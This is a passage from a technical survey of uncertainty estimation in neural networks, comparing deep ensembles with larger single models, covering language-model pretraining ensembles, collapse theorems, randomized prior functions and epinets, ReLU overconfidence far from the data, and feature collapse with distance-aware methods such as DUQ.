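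At the five larger sizes, copies of a network that split after 0.5% of training and then saw the data in different orders had 90% to 95% of the spread of independently trained networks. Different starting weights alone also produced almost the full disagreement, since changing the data order as well added only about 4%. In the standard kernel limit for wide networks, all the disagreement comes from the starting function, so networks with the same start and the same data should end up nearly identical. Training seems to amplify small differences, an effect this linear theory leaves out.

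Training ensembles of low-rank adapters (LoRA) takes less compute than continuing to train full copies of a model, but the ensemble members disagree less. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze models at 62.5% of training and trained two sets of adapters on the remaining data. The pairs had two to four times less spread than copies that continued to train all their weights. Even the largest adapters kept less than half of that spread, and only 9% to 18% of the spread between independent models. The pooled adapters also had a higher loss than a single fully trained continuation, so their closer agreement did not mean better predictions. The adapters used a different optimizer setup, which may account for part of the gap.

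If the same fractions applied to the 9.7-billion-parameter Delphi models, an adapter ensemble would reveal roughly 1% to 2% of their reducible loss. A Laplace approximation around one trained network, or a set of weights saved late in training, probably has a similar problem, because these methods also consider only weights near a single solution. A low uncertainty estimate from any of these methods is therefore weak evidence that a large model has little left to learn.

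Rewarding disagreement during training doesn't solve the problem. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues gave late branches a bonus for differing from the original run, the spread more than doubled at all four sizes tested. But the individual members became less accurate, which canceled 93% to 106% of the gain from pooling. The bonus mostly added errors that the ensemble then averaged away. This is a reason to be cautious about methods such as the conflictual loss, although that method passed its own tests of accuracy and calibration on other tasks.

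Another option, which takes less compute, is to measure the spread of a late-branched pair and divide it by the share that should remain under the branching law. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest this for estimating the average spread of independent runs before training them, but have not validated it separately. The division magnifies any error more when the split is later. It also corrects only the average, so it can't restore disagreement on particular inputs where the branches agree only because they share most of their training.

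## Does an ensemble still offer anything that one larger network does not?

Training four networks takes about as much computation as training one network with four times the parameters on the same data, so it is fairer to compare an ensemble of four with that larger network than with one of its members. When fresh data are plentiful, the larger network has usually had lower loss at the sizes tested so far. Ensembles do better when developers have to reuse a small dataset many times. Disagreement among an ensemble's members can also help identify the individual inputs on which a language model is most wrong.

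### The sceptical case

Around 2020, many researchers thought that ensembles performed well on unfamiliar inputs because their members disagreed on those inputs. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation on ensembles of five networks, using ten architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The shifted test sets were repeat collections of the two datasets, images of the same classes from another source, and artificially corrupted images.

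They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as one minus the sum of its squared probabilities. Like entropy, this measure splits into the members' average uncertainty and a term for their disagreement, which here is the variance between their predictions.

The variance across members was higher on shifted images, as expected, but so was each member's uncertainty on average. Among images with the same average member uncertainty, the variance was nearly identical for familiar and shifted ones. The variance therefore adds almost nothing to what the average member's uncertainty already indicates about whether an image is unfamiliar. Abe and colleagues showed that the variance of an exact Bayesian posterior, by contrast, stays higher on unfamiliar inputs even after accounting for noise.

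They also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that had nearly the same Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome. Both improved on a single ResNet-18, mostly on the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newly collected test set, about as high as one would expect between two equally good ensembles. An ensemble's gain in Brier score over its average member equals the variance of its members' predictions, so the members disagreed mostly on images where a larger network would also do better.

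Ensembles were also not unusually robust. A single network's accuracy on the original test set largely predicts its accuracy on a shifted one, and the same relationship held for ensembles. They were more accurate than their members on shifted images, but only by as much as their higher accuracy on the original test set predicted. Abe and colleagues still considered ensembling a reliable way to improve a network, because training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

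### Forcing the members to disagree

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023), training an ensemble's members to disagree more usually helped when the networks were small and hurt when they were large. The study trained 574 ensembles on four image datasets with objectives that rewarded or penalized disagreement to different degrees. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. Among ensembles of large networks, it worsened 61% and made no significant difference to another 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks classified 71.5% of images correctly after ordinary training, but 70.2% after training with a strong reward for disagreement.

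Their proposed explanation is that large classifiers are already confident and correct on most images. Suppose two members both give the correct class a probability of 0.99, for a pooled loss of 0.010 nats. If one member drops to 0.79 so that the two disagree, the pooled loss rises to 0.117. Small networks make more mistakes and more hesitant predictions, so more of their error can cancel. Large regression networks did benefit from the reward for disagreement, which fits this explanation, because one member's overestimate can offset another's underestimate.

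Combining different architectures makes an ensemble's members disagree more without making them worse. Abe and colleagues found that this helped slightly when they compared ensembles whose members were equally good. Choosing stronger members helped far more, even though they agreed with each other more.

### A theorem for networks with fixed features

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved that ensembles and larger models are equivalent for random-feature regressors, a simplified kind of network. These regressors turn each input into features using fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the weights that combine the features. With more features than training examples, many combinations fit the data exactly. The theorem concerns the combination with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gradient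 descent finds if the combining weights start at zero.

The prediction of a finite-width model with randomly drawn features at a new input x equals the prediction of an infinitely wide model plus an error that depends on the features drawn. Dern and colleagues showed that this error averages to exactly zero over all possible draws, so an infinite ensemble of finite-width models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model.

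It follows that the variance between members has a simple meaning. If hₘ is a model with m features and h∞ is the infinitely wide one, then

Var[hₘ(x)] = E[(hₘ(x) − h∞(x))²]

The ensemble's variance is the expected squared change in a model's prediction if its width grew to infinity. It therefore measures the effect of added capacity, and in general it is not the variance of a Bayesian posterior.

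If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the two agree up to a constant factor. With n training examples, the variance between members is proportional to s(x)/(m − n − 1), where s(x) is the posterior variance of the matching Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that works directly with functions. With ReLU features, Dern and colleagues found that the two variances differed substantially across inputs.

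The Gaussian formula also gives the variances for a finite total number of features. With 100 examples, averaging two models of 301 features each gives a variance proportional to 1/400, while one model with all 602 features has a variance proportional to 1/501, so the pair's variance is 25% higher. With 10,101 features in each model of the pair, the variances are proportional to 1/20,000 and 1/20,101, and the pair's is only 0.5% higher.

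*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) proved that a single model in this setting always has lower error than an ensemble with the same total number of features, if the single model's ridge penalty, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, has the best possible strength. The error rises as more members share the features. The theorem relies on a Gaussian approximation for the features. Splitting raises the error only slightly when every member has many more features than examples, and raises it more when members have too few features. Ensembles also came close to the lowest error over a wider range of penalties, which is useful when the penalty can't be tuned carefully.

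How far these theorems apply to real networks depends on their assumptions. The equivalence is exact only without a ridge penalty, although Dern and colleagues showed that with a small penalty the gap grows at most in proportion to it. The equivalence also depends on the zero starting point. In the standard kernel limit, each infinitely wide network keeps a random remainder of its starting function, which averaging many networks removes, so the infinite ensemble has a lower expected squared error than any single network. Most importantly, both theorems assume fixed features, while deep networks learn theirs.

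### Language models that reuse their data

The strongest evidence for ensembles comes from language models with little data and unlimited compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on many passes through the same 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, adding passes or parameters eventually raised the loss on new text.

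Much of the problem was weak regularization. Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero during training, much as a ridge penalty does, and the best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. After Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of passes for each size, the loss fell steadily with N, the number of parameters in billions:

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

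The loss of a single model would therefore approach 3.43 nats per token as the model grew without limit. Kim and colleagues estimated the corresponding limits for ensembles by fitting similar curves to loss as a function of the number of members.

| What grows without limit | Estimated limit (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Size of one model | 3.43 |
| Number of 300-million-parameter members | 3.34 |
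| The same, with settings tuned for ensembles | 3.27 |
| Number of members and size of each | 3.17 |

An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the single-model limit of 3.43. The members must be large enough, though, because even an unlimited number of 150-million-parameter models would not reach that loss.

The limits are extrapolations, and the joint limit comes from a curve fitted to the limits of other curves. But the single-model limit varied by at most 0.02 between random seeds, and the ensemble also has an advantage when its measured loss is used instead of its limit. An ensemble of eight models with 2.4 billion parameters in total had a measured loss of 3.32, while the fitted curve gives 3.45 for one model of that size.

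Ensembles also helped when Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 35.8% for one model and 40.6% for an ensemble of eight. Ordinary training on the full 73 billion tokens gave 39.2%.

*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) reports a similar advantage with 100 million tokens. For the same training compute, an ensemble of four models had a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than one model of twice the width. A single model's loss on new text reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 passes through the data and then rose. Averaging several models delayed the minimum and reduced the rise.

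Their theory explains why, using random-feature models and squared error. Let C_self be a member's expected squared error, and C_cross the expected product of two members' errors on the same input. An ensemble of S members has the error

C_cross + (C_self − C_cross)/S

If C_self is 1.0 and C_cross is 0.6, an ensemble of four members has an error of 0.7. In the analyzed case, with as many features as examples and no label noise, C_self keeps growing during long training while C_cross stays bounded, so averaging reduces the part of the error that grows. Because this growth depends on the balance between features and examples, the analysis is a model of the effect in language models, not a derivation of it.

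### Can one network hold what the ensemble learned?

Kim and colleagues also distilled an ensemble into a single model. They had eight 300-million-parameter models jointly generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original data. The best ordinarily trained model of that size had a loss of 3.57, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble. The distilled model reached 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

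A single small network can represent most of what the eight ensemble members had learned together, so the ensemble's advantage came mainly from training and not from extra capacity. Even a student that learned from just one 300-million-parameter teacher outperformed that teacher and roughly matched the single-model limit of 3.43. But distillation saves no training compute, because the ensemble must be trained first, and the student makes only one prediction per input, so the disagreement among the ensemble's members is lost.

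### When do two members beat one model of twice the size?

When data are fresh, the answer depends on how fast two gains shrink with scale. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compare S members of N parameters each with one model of S × N parameters, all trained on the same amount of data. If the size term of the loss is a/N^α, the larger model lowers the loss by

a(1 − S^−α)/N^α

Pooling lowers it by the spread, which for S members is about (1 − 1/S)c/N^γ. Because γ is smaller than α, the gain from pooling shrinks more slowly and eventually becomes the larger of the two. This happens when the number of parameters per member exceeds

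N* = [a(1 − S^−α) / (c(1 − 1/S))]^(1/(α − γ))

With illustrative values of α = 0.3 and γ = 0.15, and N in billions of parameters, doubling a model's size removes 19% of its size term, a/N^α, while pooling two members removes half of c/N^γ. The pair therefore does better than the doubled model once c/N^γ exceeds about 38% of the size term. If a/c = 4, c/N^γ is 25% of the size term at one billion parameters and reaches 38% at about 15 billion.

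The threshold is higher in a stricter comparison, where the single larger network is trained with the same compute used optimally, with √2 times the parameters and √2 times the data of each ensemble member.

| a/c | Threshold against double the size, same data | Threshold against the best use of the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 billion per member | 21 billion per member |
| 5 | 67 billion per member | 93 billion per member |

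A 25% change in a/c changes the threshold more than fourfold, because the exponent 1/(α − γ) is nearly 7. The criterion is therefore good evidence that a crossover exists, provided both power laws continue to hold, but weak evidence of where it is. For the Pythia models, given the uncertainty about the loss floor alone, the threshold for a pair could be anywhere from 3 trillion to 1,600 trillion parameters per member. For DataDecide models trained on C4, at equal training compute, the range is 20 billion to 750 billion.

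Most of the ensembles that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured had a higher loss than a single larger model. For example, an ensemble of three 21-million-parameter character-level models had a loss of 0.839 nats per byte, while one 51-million-parameter model trained on the same data had a loss of about 0.813. The gap generally narrowed as the models grew.

One exception was a pair of DataDecide models with 371 million parameters each. Their pooled loss was 0.5594 nats per byte, compared with 0.5650 for one 759-million-parameter model trained on the same amount of data. The pair had no advantage over a 598-million-parameter model that used the same total compute but more data. These models were at different stages of their learning-rate schedules, so the comparison may not hold for models that have finished training. Many ensembles also did better than one larger model on specialized text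 such as chess games, where their members disagree more.

### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict comes from differences in how much a larger model can still gain. In the fit by Kim and colleagues, the size exponent is about 1, so each doubling of model size removes half of the remaining possible gain. For models trained on fresh data, an exponent of 0.34 means that each doubling removes only about a fifth of it. A single model that reuses the same 200 million tokens therefore soon stops gaining much from size, while one trained on fresh data keeps improving for much longer.

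Overfitting from poorly tuned regularization probably explains another part of ensembles' advantage in long training runs. Ruben and colleagues showed that with fixed features, an ensemble can beat one model of the same total size only if the regularization penalty is poorly tuned. This probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, because Kim and colleagues tuned the single models extensively, though their search guaranteed only that no small change in the settings would help. The best settings for large ensembles used more passes over the data and less weight decay, so each member overfitted more and averaging removed the extra overfitting.

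That leaves learned features as the most likely cause. Ruben and colleagues argue that if their theorem fails for deep ensembles even with good tuning, feature learning must be responsible. Kim and colleagues suggest a mechanism from earlier theory, in which several different features are each enough to fit the training data, but the best predictions use all of them. A single network tends to learn only some of these features, and which ones it learns varies between training runs. The distillation result is consistent with this, since the student could represent features that it had not learned in ordinary training. However, none of these experiments measured the features directly.

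### Finding single doubtful inputs

Besides lowering average loss, an ensemble might help identify unreliable predictions, so that doubtful cases can be sent to a human. The evidence on this seems to conflict too. The 2022 study by Abe and colleagues found that disagreement among members added little to the members' own uncertainty. But in the larger public language models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested, disagreement predicted reducible loss better than one model's entropy did.

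Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement shows that an image comes from a shifted source, while Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether it shows how far a prediction is from that of a stronger model. The kind of data probably matters too. Most photographs in CIFAR-10 have one clear label, so when a classifier is uncertain, it has usually failed to learn something. Many sentences have several reasonable next words, so a language model can have high entropy without being wrong. Disagreement helps to distinguish this entropy from uncertainty about something the model has failed to learn.

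A single network's internal activations might contain the same information that an ensemble provides. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this by training a linear probe, a simple predictor that takes those activations as input, to estimate the reducible loss for each context. At the largest size in each public family, the probe did worse than both ensemble disagreement and entropy, and in three of the four families it did worse than always predicting the average. The probe was trained on only 1,152 contexts, so this is weak evidence that a better-trained probe would also do poorly.

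Whether the extra information justifies using an ensemble depends on how much it raises average loss. On ordinary web text, the DataDecide pair's average loss was not measurably higher than that of a single model trained with the same compute. For the character-level models, a larger single model would have been clearly more accurate, and at those sizes one model's entropy was also the better predictor of its errors.

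## Why can networks agree where the data say nothing?

A trained network makes a prediction for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Its predictions for these unfamiliar inputs depend on the loss function, the starting weights and the architecture. If these factors lead every network in an ensemble to the same answer, the networks agree without having learned anything about the input. This may partly explain why Abe and colleagues found disagreement so unhelpful for recognizing unfamiliar images.

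### A label that the training data cannot reveal

Adding noise to Young's hidden-coin example makes it more informative. All the training examples come from region A, where the labels are fair coin flips. Region B has one hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each label there matches it with probability 0.9. Someone who has seen only region A should forecast a 50% chance that a label in B is 1, and the entropy of that forecast is 0.693 nats. Someone who knew the bit would forecast 90% or 10%, with an entropy of 0.325 nats. The difference of 0.368 nats is epistemic uncertainty, and examples from A cannot reduce it.

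Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data one can collect. This gives three kinds of uncertainty instead of two.

| Kind of uncertainty | What would remove it | Amount for a label in B (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing | 0.325 |
| Epistemic, reducible by more of the same data | More examples from A | 0 |
| Epistemic, reducible only by different data | Examples from B | 0.368 |

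In this example, a common definition of epistemic uncertainty also conflicts with its usual measure. Many papers define it as the uncertainty that more training data would remove, and measure it with mutual information. Here the mutual information between the hidden bit and the label is 0.368 nats, and more training data removes none of it. Although "reducible" could be read as reducible by some data, not necessarily more training data, Young argues that researchers follow the literal definition in practice, for example when they validate an uncertainty estimate by showing that it falls as the training set grows.

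*Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) made the underlying point earlier, arguing that where uncertainty comes from and whether it can be reduced are separate questions. For instance, if the guidelines given to annotators affect how much their labels vary, changing the guidelines can reduce uncertainty that most people would call aleatoric. Young adds a case simple enough for proofs and exact numbers.

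One label from B cuts the 0.368 nats to 0.146, and ten cut it to less than 0.01. Real training sets may contain a few such examples by accident. If one example in a million comes from B, Young's bounds imply that at least 0.092 nats remain after 780,000 examples, but less than 0.02 after 10 million. More of the same data can therefore substitute for different data on a rare subject, but only if the training set is large enough to include examples of that subject.

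Young also claims that more data from the training region can make epistemic uncertainty worse. The argument starts from an identity for the value of a new observation Z, where J is the hidden variable, Y is the label to predict and D is the existing data:

expected fall in epistemic uncertainty = I(J; Z | D) − I(J; Z | Y, D)

If Z comes from a region that carries no information about J, the first term is zero, so the result cannot be positive. In an experiment with Gaussian processes, the epistemic term rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 training points to 0.0145 with 32.

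This result depends on what counts as epistemic. In that experiment, J indicates only which of two families the unknown function came from. Young's formula counts remaining doubt about the function itself as aleatoric, and that doubt shrinks as data arrive. If that doubt also counted as epistemic, the epistemic total could not rise on average. In the two-region example, extra data from A have no effect.

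### Why training can remove the disagreement

Suppose the training data do include labels from B, but from many separate tasks, each with its own hidden bit. A network that gives label 1 a probability of q in every task has an expected log loss of

−½ log q − ½ log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = 0.5, where it is 0.693 nats. A network that always predicted 0.9 would have a loss of 1.204 nats. Training therefore moves the prediction of every ensemble member to 0.5, whatever its starting weights.

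In an ensemble of samples from the true posterior, by contrast, half the members would predict 0.9 and half 0.1, and their mutual information would be 0.368 nats.

Young's collapse theorem generalizes this. It assumes that the networks can represent the Bayes-optimal prediction, that no other prediction has an expected loss as low, and that training gets arbitrarily close to this optimum from almost any random seed. Disagreement between ensemble members then goes to zero, while the uncertainty about the hidden variable stays the same.

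To test this, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the noisy two-region problem. Each network received 12 random bits representing labels from A and predicted a label from B. Every training step used 256 new tasks. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.231 nats after 10 steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true value stayed at 0.368. Even the early estimate reflected only differences between the random starting weights, not uncertainty about the hidden bit.

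This experiment doesn't represent an ordinary deep ensemble, whose networks would all be trained on one dataset from region A. They would have no labels from B, so the loss would not push their predictions there toward 50%. The theorem applies to models that learn across many tasks and then adapt to examples in their input. Language models resemble these to some extent, because each document has its own hidden facts.

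Reducible loss would miss the same uncertainty in such a model, because the floor of a scaling law, E, includes doubt about hidden variables. The 50% forecast is not a mistake, but the members' agreement on it is not evidence that the label is random.

### When the starting weights decide

Young's other theorem covers linear models with more weights than training examples, fitted exactly to noiseless data. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions spanned by the training inputs. For example, if a model has two weights and its only training input is (1, 0), training adjusts the first weight and leaves the second at its random starting value. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of α, predictions for the input (1, 2) have a variance of 4α² across the ensemble.

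In general, the variance at an input x is

α²‖Px‖²

where P keeps only the part of x that lies in directions absent from the training data. A Bayesian whose prior gives each weight a variance of τ² would have a posterior variance of τ²‖Px‖² instead. The ensemble is right only if α = τ. With α = 0.1 and τ = 1, its variance is 100 times too small, and if every member starts from zero, the members agree everywhere.

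In Young's experiments with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 members, the formula's median error was 1.9% as α ranged from about 0.03 to 10.

Young takes this to show that disagreement tracks the training procedure and not epistemic uncertainty. That is true of the size of the disagreement, but not of how it varies across inputs. The ratio between the two variances is (α/τ)² at every input, so for any α above zero the ensemble ranks inputs by uncertainty perfectly. That ranking is enough to choose which examples to label next, but not to decide whether the uncertainty is low enough to act on.

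Ordinary deep ensembles don't meet the assumptions of either theorem, because they train for a limited time on one dataset and learn features that a linear model lacks. Young places them between the two cases. Matching α to a prior would not be enough for deep networks either, since He and colleagues showed that an ordinary ensemble of very wide networks does not sample from a posterior. The theorems prove that networks can agree where the data don't determine the answer, but they don't show how often this happens in practice or how large the error is.

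### Giving each network its own prior

One possible remedy is to set the spread among ensemble members deliberately. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) add a second network to each member, with random weights that training never changes. The member's prediction is the sum of the trainable and fixed networks' outputs. Where there are data, the trainable network learns to cancel the fixed network's random output. Elsewhere, training does not enforce this cancellation, so the members' predictions continue to differ.

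For linear models with Gaussian noise, this procedure gives exact samples from the posterior if each member also trains on labels with fresh noise added and has the right penalty on its trainable weights. In the two-weight example, the fixed part would supply a second weight with variance τ², and the ensemble's variance at (1, 2) would be the correct 4τ².

Osband and colleagues call the linear result a sanity check, and their experiments show why it is weak evidence about deep networks. They compared two methods that are both exact for linear models. One gives each ensemble member a fixed random function, and the other pulls each member's weights toward its own random values. The test was a game in which the only worthwhile strategy is to move right at every one of up to 60 steps. Random exploration takes on the order of 2⁶⁰ attempts to learn the longest version. Ensembles of 20 networks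 with fixed random functions learned the game in a time that grew roughly as the cube of the number of steps, while pulling the weights toward random values barely helped. The performance of the first method depended on the size of the random functions, which the researcher has to choose.

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, propose judging such an ensemble's uncertainty by testing its predictions of several labels at once. Suppose a network gives a 50% chance that a person will call a drawing a rabbit and a 50% chance that they will call it a duck. If the drawing is ambiguous, one person's answer doesn't help predict the next person's, so each of the four possible pairs of answers has a probability of 25%. If the network just hasn't learned what the drawing shows, the two answers should match.

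This test would detect the collapsed ensemble. For two labels from region B, the correct probability is 41% for each matching pair and 9% for each mismatched pair. Members that all predict 50% have no extra loss on single labels, but they give every pair 25%, which adds 0.222 nats to the average log loss.

The same paper introduces the epinet, a small network attached to a large one. It takes the large network's features and a random vector as inputs, and it includes a fixed random part like the one above. Drawing new random vectors produces varied predictions without training more large networks. On ImageNet, a ResNet with an epinet predicted combinations of labels better than an ensemble of 100 ResNets, while using fewer parameters than two ResNets. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) found that the advantage over ensembles also held on shifted data.

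In a recent application, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 9 billion parameters on choices between pairs of responses. Another large model simulated the human choices. They added 100 small networks with fixed random parts to the model that predicts those choices. For each prompt, the system requested a choice between the two responses on which the 100 predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it performed as well as a standard method that used 200,000. Part of the gain came from updating the models continually during data collection.

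These results are good evidence that randomized priors help to find informative questions. They don't establish that the amount of uncertainty is right, which still depends on the chosen prior. Random priors also wouldn't prevent the collapse in Young's experiment. The loss in that experiment includes labels from B, so a flexible enough trainable network would cancel out its fixed prior network, and every member would still predict 50%.

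### Confidence far from the data

Networks can also confidently agree on a wrong answer. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU classifier assign nearly all its probability to one class.

A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. An input that keeps growing in one direction eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on, the gap between the top class's score and the others grows in proportion to the input. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the leading class a softmax probability of 88%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%. Dividing all scores by a constant, a standard way to correct overconfidence, only delays this rise in confidence. Ensemble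 members will disagree far from the data if they favor different classes there, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will favor different classes.

Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values in images of random noise by larger and larger factors until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Pixel values in real images have a maximum, but when the researchers forced the scaled images back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

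Training a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about noise cut its average confidence on noise images from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible value, without reducing accuracy. But its average confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100 stayed at 76.4%.

Two years later, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that uncertainty about the last layer's weights keeps far-away confidence below 100% in two-class problems. If the score has mean m and variance v, the prediction is approximately the sigmoid (the two-class softmax) of

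m / √(1 + πv/8)

As the input grows, both m and √v grow in proportion to it, so the ratio levels off. For a single weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, confidence levels off at 83%.

The limit can still be very high, for example above 99.9999% with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation of a weight that the data determine shrinks as 1/√N, so more training data move the limit back toward certainty, even though the added data contain no information about far-away inputs.

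Kristiadi and colleagues adjusted the prior to lower confidence on noise. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, confidence on noise images scaled up by a factor of 100 fell from 98.9% to 50.6%. Confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%.

Their follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), adds a random function whose variance grows as the cube of the distance. The ratio then goes to zero, so every class becomes equally likely far away. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gets a similar guarantee from a single network by adding an extra class, which the network predicts far from the data. These guarantees apply to inputs at extreme distances, but most unfamiliar photographs are much closer.

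### When disagreement does harm

More disagreement on unfamiliar inputs is not always an improvement. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied networks with weights sampled carefully from the posterior by a Markov chain method. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the sampled networks together beat a conventionally trained network by more than 5 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for the conventional network.

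The handwritten digits of MNIST give the simplest example of the cause. Their corner pixels are always zero, so the posterior for the weights attached to those pixels is identical to the prior. If a test image has noise in its corners, each sampled network multiplies that noise by random weights and passes the result to later layers. Averaging over the sampled networks would cancel these random contributions in a linear model, but it doesn't in a ReLU network.

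The problem extends beyond black pixels. Izmailov and colleagues proved that the posterior is as wide as the prior along any direction in which the training inputs do not vary. These are the directions that P picks out in Young's linear formula. Corruptions such as added noise move images along these directions, and caused some of the largest losses of accuracy.

Conventional training avoids the damage because weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pulls unused weights toward zero. Deep ensembles avoid it too, since each member is trained this way. Without weight decay, the unused weights would stay at their random starting values. The members therefore agree about corrupted corners because of a penalty the researcher added, not because of evidence in the training images.

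Izmailov and colleagues built a similar assumption into a Bayesian prior by giving the first layer's weights little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. This made the sampled networks competitive with deep ensembles on many corruptions, though they still did worse than a single conventional network on images with altered contrast. The prior in effect assumes that whatever never varied in training doesn't matter. This assumption works well for noise in the corner of a digit, but it would fail in Young's example, because the region never varies in training yet determines whether the hidden bit matters.

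## Can a single network tell how far an input lies from its training data?

Ensemble members can agree on an unfamiliar input because training pushed them all to the same answer. Another approach uses a single network and measures how far an input's features, the numbers its last hidden layer computes, are from those of the training examples. If they are far from the features of every training example, the network has probably learned little about inputs of that kind. This works only if the network gives unfamiliar inputs features that differ from those of the training examples, which ordinary training does not require.

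### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as a known class. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, illustrate the cause with two input variables, x₁ and x₂, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Apart from a little noise, the label depends only on the sign of x₁. A classifier can therefore use the single feature h = x₁ and discard x₂ without losing accuracy. The input (1, 1000) then has the same feature as (1, 0), even though its second value is a thousand standard deviations from the mean.

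Whether this is a fault depends on what x₂ measures. If it is a medical test result, a doctor would want to know about such an extreme value. If it is the temperature on a distant planet, the network should ignore it. We can't tell from the training data which case applies, because x₂ never affected the labels.

Some training objectives encourage feature collapse. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained a network to separate two round clusters of points in a plane. The network squeezed the plane onto a line, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them. They trace the problem to a penalty, log|K + σ²I|, in the objective for networks that end in a Gaussian process. K contains the similarity between the features of each pair of training examples, and σ² is the noise variance.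 The penalty falls as features become more similar, so training pulls them together wherever this doesn't interfere with fitting the labels. For two examples with similarity k and σ² = 0.1, the determinant is 1.1² − k², so the penalty falls from 0.19 at k = 0 to −1.56 at k = 1.

Ordinary classifiers often show a related effect, neural collapse, when training continues long after they fit the data. The features of all training examples in a class converge to one point, and the points for different classes become evenly spaced. This doesn't imply that unfamiliar inputs collapse too. Compact classes leave more empty space where unfamiliar inputs could land, but a network that has learned to ignore the differences between dogs may also ignore what distinguishes them from an unfamiliar animal, such as a wolf.

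*MahaVar* (2026) uses this geometry to detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose three class points form a triangle with sides of length 1. A familiar input at one corner is at distances 0, 1 and 1 from the class points, while an input at the center is 0.58 from each. The method therefore uses both the distance to the nearest class and how much the distances vary between classes.

### Preserving distances

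The usual remedy for feature collapse is to require that the feature map h roughly preserves distances. For every pair of inputs x and x′, it should satisfy

L₁·d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂·d(x, x′)

where d is the distance between inputs and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound rules out collapse, because different inputs must have different features. The upper bound prevents a tiny change in the input from moving the features a long way.

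Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) obtain such bounds from residual connections in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. A residual block outputs x + g(x), where g(x) is a correction to the input x. Suppose the corrections for two inputs never differ by more than α times the distance between the inputs, where α is below 1. The block then multiplies that distance by at least 1 − α, when the corrections move the inputs directly toward each other, and by at most 1 + α, when they push the inputs directly apart. After B such blocks, the bounds are L₁ = (1 − α)ᴮ and L₂ = (1 + α)ᴮ.

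Spectral normalization limits α. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. At each training step, the method estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen limit c, scales the matrix down so that the norm equals c. A ReLU never increases distances, so a correction with one weight matrix has an α of at most c.

This guarantee is weak in deep networks. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, the distance between two inputs' features could be anywhere from a thousandth of the original distance to 58 times it. In practice the guarantee may not apply at all. For their 2021 method, van Amersfoort and colleagues set c to 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but the argument gives a positive lower bound only for values below 1. They also acknowledge that the layers that reduce an image's resolution don't satisfy the bounds.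 The evidence for these methods therefore comes more from experiments than from the theorem.

### Four ways to measure the distance

**DUQ** (deterministic uncertainty quantification) comes from the 2020 paper that named feature collapse. It keeps a center e_c for each class, which is a running average of that class's transformed features. At test time, it computes a similarity to each center:

K_c = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

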